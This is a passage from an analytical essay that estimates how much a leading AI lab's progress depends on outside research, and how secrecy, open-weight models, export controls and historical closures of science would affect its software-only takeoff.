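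This comparison mixes different tests and scales. Leading labs produced some of the public progress themselves, so the proportions are too high for those labs. But small experiments miss gains that appear only in large models, which may make the proportions too low. The comparison still suggests that a leading lab's outside share is probably well below the 70–90% found by counting every technique the lab has ever borrowed.

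| Case | Outside share, $s$ | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | Private data supplies most gains, and the lab would soon find most outside ideas itself |
| Middle | 0.4 | Outsiders supply about half of recent ideas about model design, but much less of the data work |
| High | 0.8 | Outsiders supply most important ideas, and the lab could not easily find them alone |

The low case rests on the tenfold estimate of annual progress and on the recent techniques in DeepSeek-V3, most of which came from DeepSeek itself. It also depends on how easy ideas are to rediscover. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2018 argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a large budget and all the non-AI technology of 2017, could nearly match the best machine learning of 2017 within three years. If that is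 right, ideas follow quickly once good hardware and data exist, and a well-funded lab needs outsiders less. Others think progress takes a long series of improvements and thousands of person-years, in which case losing outside help would slow a lab much more. The low case does not go below 0.2 because even leading labs keep hiring from rivals and reading their papers, which they probably wouldn't do if they learned almost nothing.

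The middle case assumes that data supplies two thirds of a lab's gains, and that outsiders supply a quarter of those gains and between half and four fifths of the rest. The half and four fifths are roughly the outside shares of recent techniques and of all techniques in Llama 3. Together, these assumptions put the outside share of all gains between 0.33 and 0.43. The quarter is a guess, and so is the assumption that the two thirds found in small models applies to large ones. The outside share would be higher if data mattered less at the frontier, and lower if the lab would have found many of the outside ideas itself. A value of 0.4 is a reasonable compromise, but the evidence can't rule out 0.3 or 0.5.

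The high case is based on the full counts of techniques, which gave 71% for DeepSeek-V3 and 83% for Llama 3, and on the 88% of measured gains that came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. These figures are too high in an ordinary year for a lab that keeps everything it already knows. They would be about right if outsiders were about to publish something as important as the Transformer and the lab had no similar idea of its own.

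## What secrecy cuts off and what it leaves open

The outside share measures how much research a lab would have to replace if nothing new reached it from outside. Going internal would not necessarily have that effect. A lab that stops publishing ends its outflow of ideas to others, but its inflow of ideas from elsewhere can continue for as long as other people publish, because anyone can read a paper or download an open-weight model without giving anything in return.

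### The argument for a loss

The case that a secret lab would slow down for lack of outside ideas goes roughly like this:

1. A leading lab gets a substantial part of its algorithmic progress from outside research.
2. A lab that goes internal stops sharing its own research.
3. A lab that stops sharing its research stops receiving other people's.
4. So a lab that goes internal loses a substantial part of its progress.

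There is evidence that labs depend on outside research, although the share could be anywhere from a fifth to four fifths. A lab that keeps its work internal stops sharing almost by definition, though departing staff still carry some ideas out. But this is a weak reason to think it would stop receiving outside research. OpenAI could use FlashAttention, from Stanford researchers, whether or not it had recently published anything itself, and anyone can download Moonshot's weights.

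The argument holds only if something else that tends to accompany secrecy reduces the inflow from outside. Hiring restrictions would reduce it. Rivals might also stop sharing their work, colleagues elsewhere might stop talking to a lab that tells them nothing, or the lab might get so far ahead that outsiders' results no longer help it.

### What the leading labs still publish

Rivals have the same reason for secrecy as the lab, since competitors copy published methods. The three leading American labs have already moved far toward secrecy. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the mix of its training data. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said the same year that it generally did not publish research that makes AI better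 at tasks in general, because it did not want to speed up progress.

Google DeepMind published freely for longer, but the Financial Times reported in 2025 that it had placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considers strategic. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper it was hard to imagine the company releasing the Transformer work for general use now. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an embargo on one such paper could matter more than the loss of many minor ones.

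Companies can change these rules without announcing it, so their releases are a better guide to what they do. The documents that accompany new closed models mostly cover test results and safety measures. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 describes the training data only by type, such as public web pages, non-public data from third parties and text Anthropic generated itself. The gpt-oss card is similarly vague about reinforcement learning. The leading labs still publish a good deal on safety and on how models work internally, and some of that could help a rival build better models.

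A leading lab therefore already learns little about training from its closest rivals' papers. Some of the companies whose techniques Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used would probably not publish the same work today. If the three labs stopped publishing altogether, each would lose less than those examples suggest, because its rivals already withhold some of their research.

### The open-weight developers

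Much of the detailed information about very large models now comes from developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and the phone maker Xiaomi. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with about three trillion parameters and more post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares it with Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's latest models. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model 55 on its main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

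How far these developers trail the frontier affects how much they can teach it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day each open model's weights became public and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The comparison uses a different Artificial Analysis index, which keeps one scale over time:

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
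|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so open models were about three months behind. This lag had grown from 64 days because it increases each day until someone releases a better open model.

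Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, which would make the open models look closer than they are. Raschka points out that the closed labs may have reached each score earlier with private models. A leading lab is thus probably more than three months ahead of the open developers, but nobody outside the leading labs knows how much more.

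A trailing model can still contain a new idea, because its score also depends on compute and data. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot credits K3's performance to a new optimiser, a form of attention that uses less compute on long texts, a new version of residual connections and a new mixture-of-experts design. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips pushes developers like Moonshot toward risky ideas that save compute, whereas a failed idea is a far bigger loss for a frontier lab because its training runs are much larger. The leader would want similar savings in a software-only takeoff, because its hardware would also be fixed. But Epoch AI also thinks that labs with more compute produce more of the important innovations, since they can run more experiments.

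Weights also reveal less about some improvements than about others. K3.1 Pro differs from K3 mainly in its later training. Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task at once, and reworked its system so that extra compute kept producing gains. It announced these changes in a launch post that mostly listed benchmark gains, not in a technical report (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A rival can read the number of layers from the files, but not the tasks Moonshot trained on or how it stabilised the training. If progress continues to shift toward reinforcement learning, a leading lab will learn less from open weights than it used to, even if every developer keeps releasing them.

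The supply of open models also depends on a few companies' decisions. According to 佘, after K3 came out in July 2026, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models until K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI describes companies moving both toward and away from open releases. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba has leaned toward closed releases. Meta went from championing open models to planning a closed one, possibly with open versions to follow.

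### China's draft export controls

Governments could also reduce the flow. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list, including some used in large models, AI agents and computing clusters, with public comment open until 15 November. The notice (商务部, 2026) excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including by licensing them for use abroad.

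The ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that companies making new open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, granted more or less on application. Customers abroad could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would cover companies that install a restricted model on computers overseas, but these companies could also get automatic licences if the model ran on their own cloud. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to an account affiliated with state media cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

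As written, the draft leaves a leading American lab's access to Chinese open models almost untouched. The risk is that even an automatic licensing system gives officials a way to refuse a licence later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The research firm Trivium China also says Washington is moving to restrict Chinese models' entry into the United States. A ban on using Chinese models in products would hurt ordinary businesses more than a leading lab, which mainly wants to learn from their design, but a ban on downloading them could stop the lab from studying them.

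### Channels that need something in return

Of all the ways a lab learns from outsiders, gossip most clearly depends on what the lab shares in return. In 1987 the economist Eric von Hippel described how engineers at American steel mini-mills regularly shared know-how with engineers at competing firms and expected them to return the favour. AI researchers trade hints in a similar way at conferences and among friends. Someone who isn't allowed to talk about work will probably hear less from friends at other labs after a while. The claim that a lab stops receiving when it stops sharing is therefore roughly right for gossip, though a silent lab would still overhear some, and nobody has measured how much useful information travels this way.

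Secrecy can also cut off customer feedback if it means not releasing models at all. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area in which closed labs could dominate open models, perhaps by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. A lab that hides its methods but still sells its models keeps this advantage, while a lab that reserves its best model for its own staff has a few thousand users instead of millions, most of whom use it for research and engineering. Losing customer feedback could slow progress on everything except research skill, although this feedback isn't a research spillover.

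### A leader that is too far ahead

Outside research also loses value when the leader has already made the same discoveries. Three months is a modest lag at today's pace, and larger labs are still interested in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's designs. In a fast takeoff, most outside papers would describe improvements that the leader had made long before or no longer needed, although a mathematical result that its AI had missed would still be useful.

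Secrecy would not cause this loss, however. A leader that published everything would find outsiders' work just as outdated, or somewhat less so if outsiders could use its ideas to catch up. A forecast that subtracts the value of outside research once because the lab is secret and again because it is far ahead counts the same loss twice.

### Three degrees of closure

The channels that survive depend on who else closes, and on whether the lab blocks its own inflow:

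| Channel | One silent lab | All leading labs silent | Full seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything learned so far | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| University papers | Open | Open | Closed |
| Open-weight models and code | Open | Open | Closed |
| Other leading labs' papers | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Other leading labs' products | Open | Open while they release them | Closed |
| Recruits from rivals | Narrower | Narrower | Closed |
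| Informal exchange | Weaker | Mostly closed | Closed |

If one lab goes silent while the rest of the world keeps publishing, it loses little. It gives up some gossip and perhaps some recruits, but it can still read all the published research. This would be the natural case to assume if a takeoff began in a single company while everyone else carried on as before.

If all the leading labs stopped publishing, the effect on each would depend on what universities and open-weight developers could supply. Universities supplied about a quarter of the borrowed techniques in Barnett's catalogue. Open-weight developers would add to that, and recruits would still bring news from rivals. Perhaps half of a leading lab's current inflow of outside ideas would survive, though a third or two thirds would be just as easy to defend. In late 2026, the AI industry is already closer to this situation than to one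 where a single lab stops publishing and the rest continue.

A full seal is harder to explain, because the lab would give up freely available research and secrecy alone doesn't require that. Operators of classified networks use devices that let data pass in only one direction, so a sealed project could import every new paper and model in bulk without sending anything out. Its staff might refuse outside weights or code for fear of hidden backdoors, but they could still read the papers. Even strict security would therefore probably leave the project with most written research, while cutting off recruits and conversations with outside researchers.

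A project under government control could come closest to complete secrecy. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project", in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. They consider the risk unacceptable, but want research on how any such project could protect its algorithmic secrets and bring in other AI projects at home and abroad. If it brought them in, much outside research would become internal.

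In the earlier invented example, a lab has 20 units of research input of its own and gets 40 from outside. Suppose a government merges that lab with two others of the same size into one sealed project. The project now does 60 units itself and receives nothing from outside, so its research input is the same as the single open lab's was. But it has to pay for all 60 units, and the labs left outside lose access to them.

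### What the rivals lose

The ideas that a silent lab keeps to itself would have helped its competitors. It can therefore move more slowly than before and still gain on them. To see when, suppose that six labs each do 20 units of research. Each can use 40% of what the others publish, and informal exchange and staff moves add nothing:

| Who closes | Research input of each closed lab | Research input of each open lab |
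|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 60 |
| One lab goes silent but keeps reading | 60 | 52 |
| Three labs go silent but keep reading | 44 | 36 |
| One lab seals itself completely | 20 | 52 |

When three labs go silent, each loses more than a quarter of its research input, while the open labs lose 40% of theirs. The open labs stop receiving research from all three silent labs, but each silent lab loses only the other two as sources. The silent labs slow down less than the open labs, so they pull ahead. If the parallel-work penalty, $\lambda$, is 0.5 and all the labs start from the same software level, the silent labs' software would improve about 11% faster than the open labs'.

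The sealed lab alone falls behind, because the open labs can still use each other's work, much as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have built on one another's designs. It would need some other advantage to stay ahead, and by this estimate, automating its research before the others did would be more than enough.

A lab that stops releasing its models also prevents others from training on their outputs. The closed labs already try to prevent this while still selling access. According to 佘, three American security agencies acted against the practice in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI published its first report on countering it. 佘 takes K3.1 Pro's strong results as evidence that Chinese labs don't depend on imitation, but this evidence is weak because K3.1 Pro was built on K3, which Moonshot trained before the autumn measures.

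Whether the leader's relative gain lasts is a question Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take up, though they look only at the developers who trail and not at any slowdown of the leader. They compare frontier developers, which spend more on compute every year, with "meek" ones on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware, which improves by a factor $g_h$ of 1.36 a year, and from shared progress in algorithms and data, $g_a$, of 2.8. Only the frontier developers also increase their spending, by a factor $g_i$ of 3. A meek developer then follows the same path as the frontier at a fraction $\rho$ of its speed:

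$$\rho = \frac{\ln(g_h \, g_a)}{\ln(g_h \, g_a \, g_i)} \approx 0.55$$

Secrecy lowers $\rho$, the speed of outsiders' progress relative to the frontier's. If half of the progress in algorithms and data, on a logarithmic scale, stays inside the frontier labs, $\rho$ is about 0.34, so outsiders need about three years to cover what the frontier covers in one. If hardware and spending were fixed for everyone, the same degree of secrecy would give a $\rho$ of 0.5, while full sharing would give a $\rho$ of 1 and no gap.

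The lasting effect depends on how people measure capability. Let $P(C)$ be the performance a model reaches with effective compute $C$, let $C_0$ be the starting amount, and suppose that effective compute grows by a factor $b$ each year for the leader and a smaller factor $a$ for the others. The gap closes in the long run if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

for every $b > a > 1$. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this holds for any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A measure without a limit passes only if it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is very slow indeed. The length of task that an AI can complete grows much faster than that, so on that measure the leader stays ahead for good. They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants each piece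 to be correct, and will eventually see little difference between the leading model and a cheaper one. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will always prefer the leader's.

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary ideas could slow the followers substantially. They argue that their result still holds in the long run as long as some shared progress continues, because $a$ stays above 1. Universities and open-weight developers would probably be enough to keep it there. But even on measures with an upper limit, the gap widens before it narrows, and a takeoff lasting a year or so could end before the narrowing began.

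## What earlier closures of science and secret research show

No leading AI lab has cut itself off from outside research, so nobody has measured how much that would slow it down. The closest evidence comes from other fields, where wars and governments have suddenly stopped researchers from sharing their work, and from economists' estimates of how much firms normally gain from each other's research.

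### Enemy science in the First World War

Before 1914, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and British and French scientists had won another 35%. The First World War put Germany on the opposite side from Britain and France. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian scientists until 1926.

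*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used the entry stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long foreign journals took to arrive. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. The share of citations that scientists gave to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to work from their own country. Citations to the enemy's prewar work did not fall, so the cause was probably that most scientists had not seen the new papers, rather than hostility.

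To find out what this did to their output, Iaria and colleagues needed scientists who had depended on enemy research to different degrees. For each field in each country, they worked out where the research cited in papers from 1905 to 1913 had come from. They concentrated on frontier research, meaning the papers that ended up among the most cited 1%, 3% or 5%. Two American fields show the contrast:

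| Source of the frontier research they cited | US biochemists | US biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy camp (mainly Germany) | 32% | 6% |
| Friendly foreign countries (mainly Britain) | 12% | 27% |
| United States | 56% | 67% |

They then followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals. After 1914, American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than if their output had changed in line with the biologists'. Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, published 55% fewer papers than scientists who had relied only on frontier research from their own countries.

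Breakthroughs fell even more than ordinary papers. Iaria and colleagues counted as a breakthrough each Nobel nominee's most cited paper from before their last nomination. In fields that depended on foreign work, a scientist's chance of writing such a paper in a given year had been about one in a thousand, and they estimate that it fell to about zero. This estimate is less certain than the one for ordinary papers because the sample contains only 234 nominees.

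Losing access to the top 1% of research reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. This fits the pattern in AI, where the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied most of the measured gains in training efficiency.

The war also disrupted science by other means, since armies drafted students and governments put chemists to work on poison gas. The result held when Iaria and colleagues left out the chemists, allowed for war deaths and counted only papers in journals from the scientist's own camp. But scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much, and the data can't firmly separate the two effects. The scientists who had relied on enemy research also still hadn't recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended, so something besides late journals may have held them back.

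Even so, the loss is larger than the takeoff equation predicts. If citation shares measure research input and enemy research disappeared completely, the biochemists would keep 68% of their input and the biologists 94%, a 28% loss for the biochemists relative to the biologists. With a parallel-work penalty, $\lambda$, of 0.5, the biochemists would work about 15% more slowly, but their output fell by a third. Papers and citations are only rough measures of progress and input, but the gap is what one would expect if outside ideas make a scientist's own work more productive, as Muon did for Moonshot, instead of just adding to it.

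### Patents that Washington kept secret

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm national defence. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on about one application in 25, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other subjects. An inventor who broke an order could go to prison for two years. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once.

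Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this abrupt ending to measure how secrecy affected later invention. The paper compares secret patents from early in the war, which waited about two and a half extra years for publication, with those from 1945, which waited hardly any longer than usual. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials picked out the important inventions to keep secret, and on average these patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as other patents of the same type and year.

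Secrecy reduced follow-on work on inventions from firms that had no research contract with the government. These firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference came from other firms' citations, since a firm could keep building on its own secret invention. Inventors three or four years later cited the long-secret patents less, but the gap then faded. Gross calls this a "missing generation" of follow-on invention.

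Gross found no such loss for inventions by contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of America's wartime research. Contractors could ask permission to share secret work, especially with military suppliers, which may be why others kept building on their inventions. Secret research seems to lose less when the organizations doing it can share work with each other than when each firm has to keep its work to itself.

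Firms with a high share of secret patents were also less likely to patent in the same technology afterwards, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without contracts. But a secrecy order also stopped a firm from selling its invention, so lost profits may explain the drop in patenting better than lost knowledge. Almost no new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the product catalogues that the chemical company Du Pont issued in 1944 and 1946, compared with about 10% of other new terms.

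The evidence on follow-on invention has gaps. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so early follow-on work is missing. Patent examiners chose most of the citations, so a citation shows that two inventions are similar but not that one inventor learned from the other. Gross got a similar result by tracing new technical words through patent titles, though with a much smaller sample.

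All of this evidence is about ideas leaving a firm. Gross measured how much other inventors lost when a firm had to keep its work secret, but not the effect on that firm of missing other people's research.

### What firms gain from each other

Economists describe spillovers by comparing the private return on research, which is what a firm earns on an extra dollar of its own research, with the social return, which is what the whole economy gains from that dollar. The social return is higher if other firms can use the results. But it can be lower, because some of the firm's profit may come from taking a rival's customers, which is no gain to the economy.

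Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects by measuring how close firms are in two ways. Firms that patent in the same kinds of technology can learn from each other, while firms that sell the same products compete for customers. The research available for firm $i$ to learn from is:

$$\text{Pool}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} T_{ij} \, G_j$$

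Here $G_j$ is firm $j$'s accumulated research, and $T_{ij}$ measures how similar the two firms' patents are, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix of technologies). The pool corresponds to $\omega R_{\text{out}}$ in the equation for a single lab. A second pool uses similarity of sales instead of patents. Because a boom could raise every firm's research and productivity together, Bloom and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax incentives to isolate the effect of research. They found that the social return was at least twice the private return.

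Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 and 1,985 American firms, up from 705. They estimated that research returned 14% to the firm doing it and 58% to the economy as a whole. Spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, though they were temporarily larger during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004.

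These figures suggest an outside share for the average firm, but they are a poor guide to a leading AI lab. Other firms receive $44 of the $58, or 76%. Since each firm also benefits from the others' research, the average firm might get about three quarters of its research gains from other firms' work, close to the high case of 0.8 for an AI lab. But the average firm in the sample is small compared with the pool of research it draws on, whereas a leading AI lab does a large part of its field's research. The estimates also measure what firms produce and sell, while a cut-off lab would lose something narrower, the help that outside ideas give to its next round of research.

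Patent citations suggest that bigger players depend less on outsiders. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) studied more than 36 million patents from around the world and found that 70% of citations in American patents went to other American patents. In most other countries, including China, Germany and South Korea, the domestic share was well below half. An American national project would therefore keep most of its usual sources if it could bring in the country's other researchers.

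Estimates for the whole economy are larger still, but they are less relevant to a single lab. Innovation Growth Lab's review *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* reports a headline figure of about $13.30 in benefits for each dollar spent on research. The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers got this number by comparing actual growth with a hypothetical economy in which innovation stops. Much of the benefit goes to people who use better products, and they would go on using them whether or not a particular lab could read its rivals' papers.

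### Public research and private research

If the leading labs all stopped publishing, much of the research still published would come from universities and other publicly funded researchers. In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, Dyèvre (2023) compared spillovers from public and private research, using listed American firms and their patents from 1950 to 2020. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, and applicants can't choose their examiner, so some firms happened to have more newly patented research close to their own technology. Dyèvre found that spillovers from publicly funded research raised firms' productivity two to three times as much as spillovers from private research.

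Publicly funded patents were more than twice as likely as private ones to rely on scientific publications, and more likely to open new fields. Small firms benefited most from publicly funded research, perhaps because they can afford less research of their own. This is some reason to expect that losing university research would hurt a lab more than the small number of techniques borrowed from universities suggests. But Dyèvre's results concern productivity over many years, and a new field that takes a decade to raise productivity would matter little in a takeoff that lasts a year.

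Patent citations probably miss much of what outsiders contribute, as do the references in AI labs' technical reports. Innovation Growth Lab describes a study by Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan of US Department of Energy grants to small businesses. For each patent that a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced three more. Myers and Lanahan identified these spillovers by matching the wording of the grant programmes to the technologies in later patents. Citations alone would have missed about half of them.

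### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb is the best-known example of secret research that moved quickly. The army took charge in the summer of 1942, and the project tested a bomb in July 1945. But it started from a large body of published work. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported splitting uranium, and laboratories in several countries confirmed it within weeks. A review article a year later covered nearly 100 papers on the subject. American physicists did not agree to hold back their results until 1940.

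The project also took in the people most likely to produce further outside ideas. Enrico Fermi had left Italy, Hans Bethe had left Germany, and Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller had come from Hungary by way of Germany. In 1941 the British government gave the Americans a secret report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and from late 1943 it sent its own scientists to work on the project. The closure was therefore more like a merger of several leading labs than a single lab cutting itself off from outside research.

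The project also didn't work with fixed resources. It cost about $2 billion at the time and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Its speed shows that a huge increase in research input can outweigh the slowdown from secrecy. We can't tell how large that slowdown was, because nobody knows how fast the same people would have worked in the open.

Germany's uranium project is a small example of how secrecy can hinder outsiders. In early 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor. His graphite was impure. Fermi and Szilard's group had already found that graphite could work, but had kept the result secret. The German researchers chose heavy water instead, which was scarce. However, another German physicist soon pointed out the impurities, and historians disagree about whether Bothe's mistake or the price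 of pure graphite mattered more in that choice. If it was the price, German researchers had already made up for the unpublished result by finding the problem themselves.

The Manhattan Project's patents stayed sealed when the Patent Office lifted its other secrecy orders, so Gross leaves them out of the analysis. The best evidence on wartime secrecy therefore does not cover that project.

### How far this carries over to an AI lab

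Scientists in the warring countries of the First World War are the closest match for a lab that seals itself off, or for one whose rivals all stop publishing, because they lost access to research from the other camp. Scientists in neutral countries are a better guide to a lab that stops publishing but keeps reading, since they could still follow research from both camps. Their citations of foreign work did not fall during the war or the boycott.

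The enemy camps were only partly closed. Scientists could still read journals from their own country and its allies, and German journals did eventually reach Harvard. A fully sealed lab would lose more kinds of outside research than the American biochemists did. But most of those biochemists worked in small university groups, while a leading AI lab has thousands of staff who can share ideas with each other.

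AI research also moves much faster than science did in the 1910s. A productive scientist then might publish one paper a year, and might lose a project or two to a delay of 500 days. Where the dates are known, labs have taken between five and 21 months to adopt outside techniques, so the same delay today would make many ideas out of date before a lab could start using them. A takeoff would end before the delay did, but it would also end before outsiders finished many of the ideas they were working on.

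The largest difference is that a lab with automated researchers could put many of them to work on the missing ideas, whereas biochemists in 1915 could not create more biochemists to rediscover what the Germans had found. The lab would still need computing power to test those ideas. The historical losses are therefore most relevant before full automation, while a lab's progress still depends on a limited number of people.

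## How outside research changes the estimated returns to research

Many estimates of the returns to research, $r$, are close enough to the threshold of 1 that a modest error in measuring the growth of software quality or research input could change whether they imply a takeoff. Outside research is a likely source of error because a lab's software benefits from everyone's ideas, while the measured research input often covers only one field or one lab.

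Software growth depends heavily on which side of the threshold $r$ falls. Chan and colleagues use estimates in which $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.39. Under those estimates, software grows ten times as fast as today once its quality has doubled about 8.5 times, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If $\lambda$ were 0.39 below $\beta$ instead, software would grow at a tenth of today's pace after the same number of doublings.

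### Counting papers, or counting one lab

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research input in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a November 2025 newsletter in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series. The first was to count the papers published in a field. This gave an $r$ of 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

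A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which came from computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would count too much, because many are irrelevant to language models. Davidson and Houlden's $r$ of 1.2 has a similar weakness, since it starts from the number of researchers in a single field.

Ho and Whitfill then measured the input of one lab, OpenAI, in the years after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They combined its staff and its compute in this formula, where each $g$ is a growth rate and $\epsilon$ is the weight of compute in research:

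$$r = \frac{g_{\text{software}}}{\epsilon \, g_{\text{compute}} + (1-\epsilon) \, g_{\text{staff}}}$$

| Quantity | Value | In other words | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 1.3 a year | 3.7-fold a year | OpenAI's spending on compute |
| Staff growth | 0.85 a year | 2.3-fold a year | OpenAI's headcount |
| Weight of compute | 0.67 | Two thirds of research input | Share of the research budget |
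| Software growth | 1.1 a year | 3-fold a year | Training efficiency of language models |

The growth rates are continuous, so 1.1 a year means multiplying by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3. The weight comes from OpenAI's budget. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab divides its budget to get the most research, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research rises when that input rises by 1%. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute was 59% of the total. A fuller analysis, which counted only research staff but included their stock in the company, gave about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the midpoint.

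With these numbers, research input grew by $0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 \approx 1.15$ a year, so $r$ is $1.1/1.15$, or about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues got about 1 with a similar calculation, assuming that a lab's research input and its software both triple every year.

The estimate needs a further adjustment for a software-only takeoff, because compute is fixed. Labour has a weight of one third, so when software doubles and the lab can run twice as many AI researchers, its research input rises by only a third of a doubling. The figure to compare with the threshold is therefore a third of 0.96, or about 0.32, and progress would slow quickly.

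Dividing $r$ by three assumes a middle case between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting results. The estimate of $r$ should stay at 0.96 if labour easily replaces compute, and should fall to less than a third of that if labour can hardly replace compute at all.

### Adding the outside share

OpenAI's staff and compute leave out everyone else whose ideas OpenAI used. To include them, treat the lab's input as the sum of its own research and the outside research that reaches it. The growth rate of a sum is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their sizes. With $s$ as the outside share:

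$$g_R = (1-s) \, g_{\text{inside}} + s \, g_{\text{outside}}$$

If outside research has grown more slowly than the lab's own, total research input has grown more slowly than the lab's input alone. The same software progress then came from a smaller increase in research, so $r$ is higher than an estimate based only on the lab's input. Ho and Whitfill think such estimates are probably too low for this reason. AI companies were almost doubling their staff each year and OpenAI had more than doubled its compute in a year, while universities' share of notable models had fallen. They did not calculate a correction, because nobody has good data on how much compute academics have used over time.

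An illustration gives a sense of the size. Suppose that half of the input behind OpenAI's progress came from outside, and that this half grew at 0.3 a year, or about 35%. Both numbers are invented. Total input then grew at about 0.73 a year instead of 1.15, and $r$ rises from 0.96 to about 1.5. After the cut for fixed compute it is about 0.5. The same calculation with other outside shares, including the low, middle and high cases of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, gives:

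| Outside share, $s$ | Growth of total input | $r$ | $r$ with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 2.34 | 0.78 |

With fixed compute, the estimated returns stay below 1 in every row. Reaching 1 would require an outside share of about 92%, which is hard to believe for a leading lab. But if AI researchers can easily replace compute, the column before the fixed-compute one applies, and there even an outside share of 20% changes the forecast from slowly fading to accelerating progress.

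### Which outsiders

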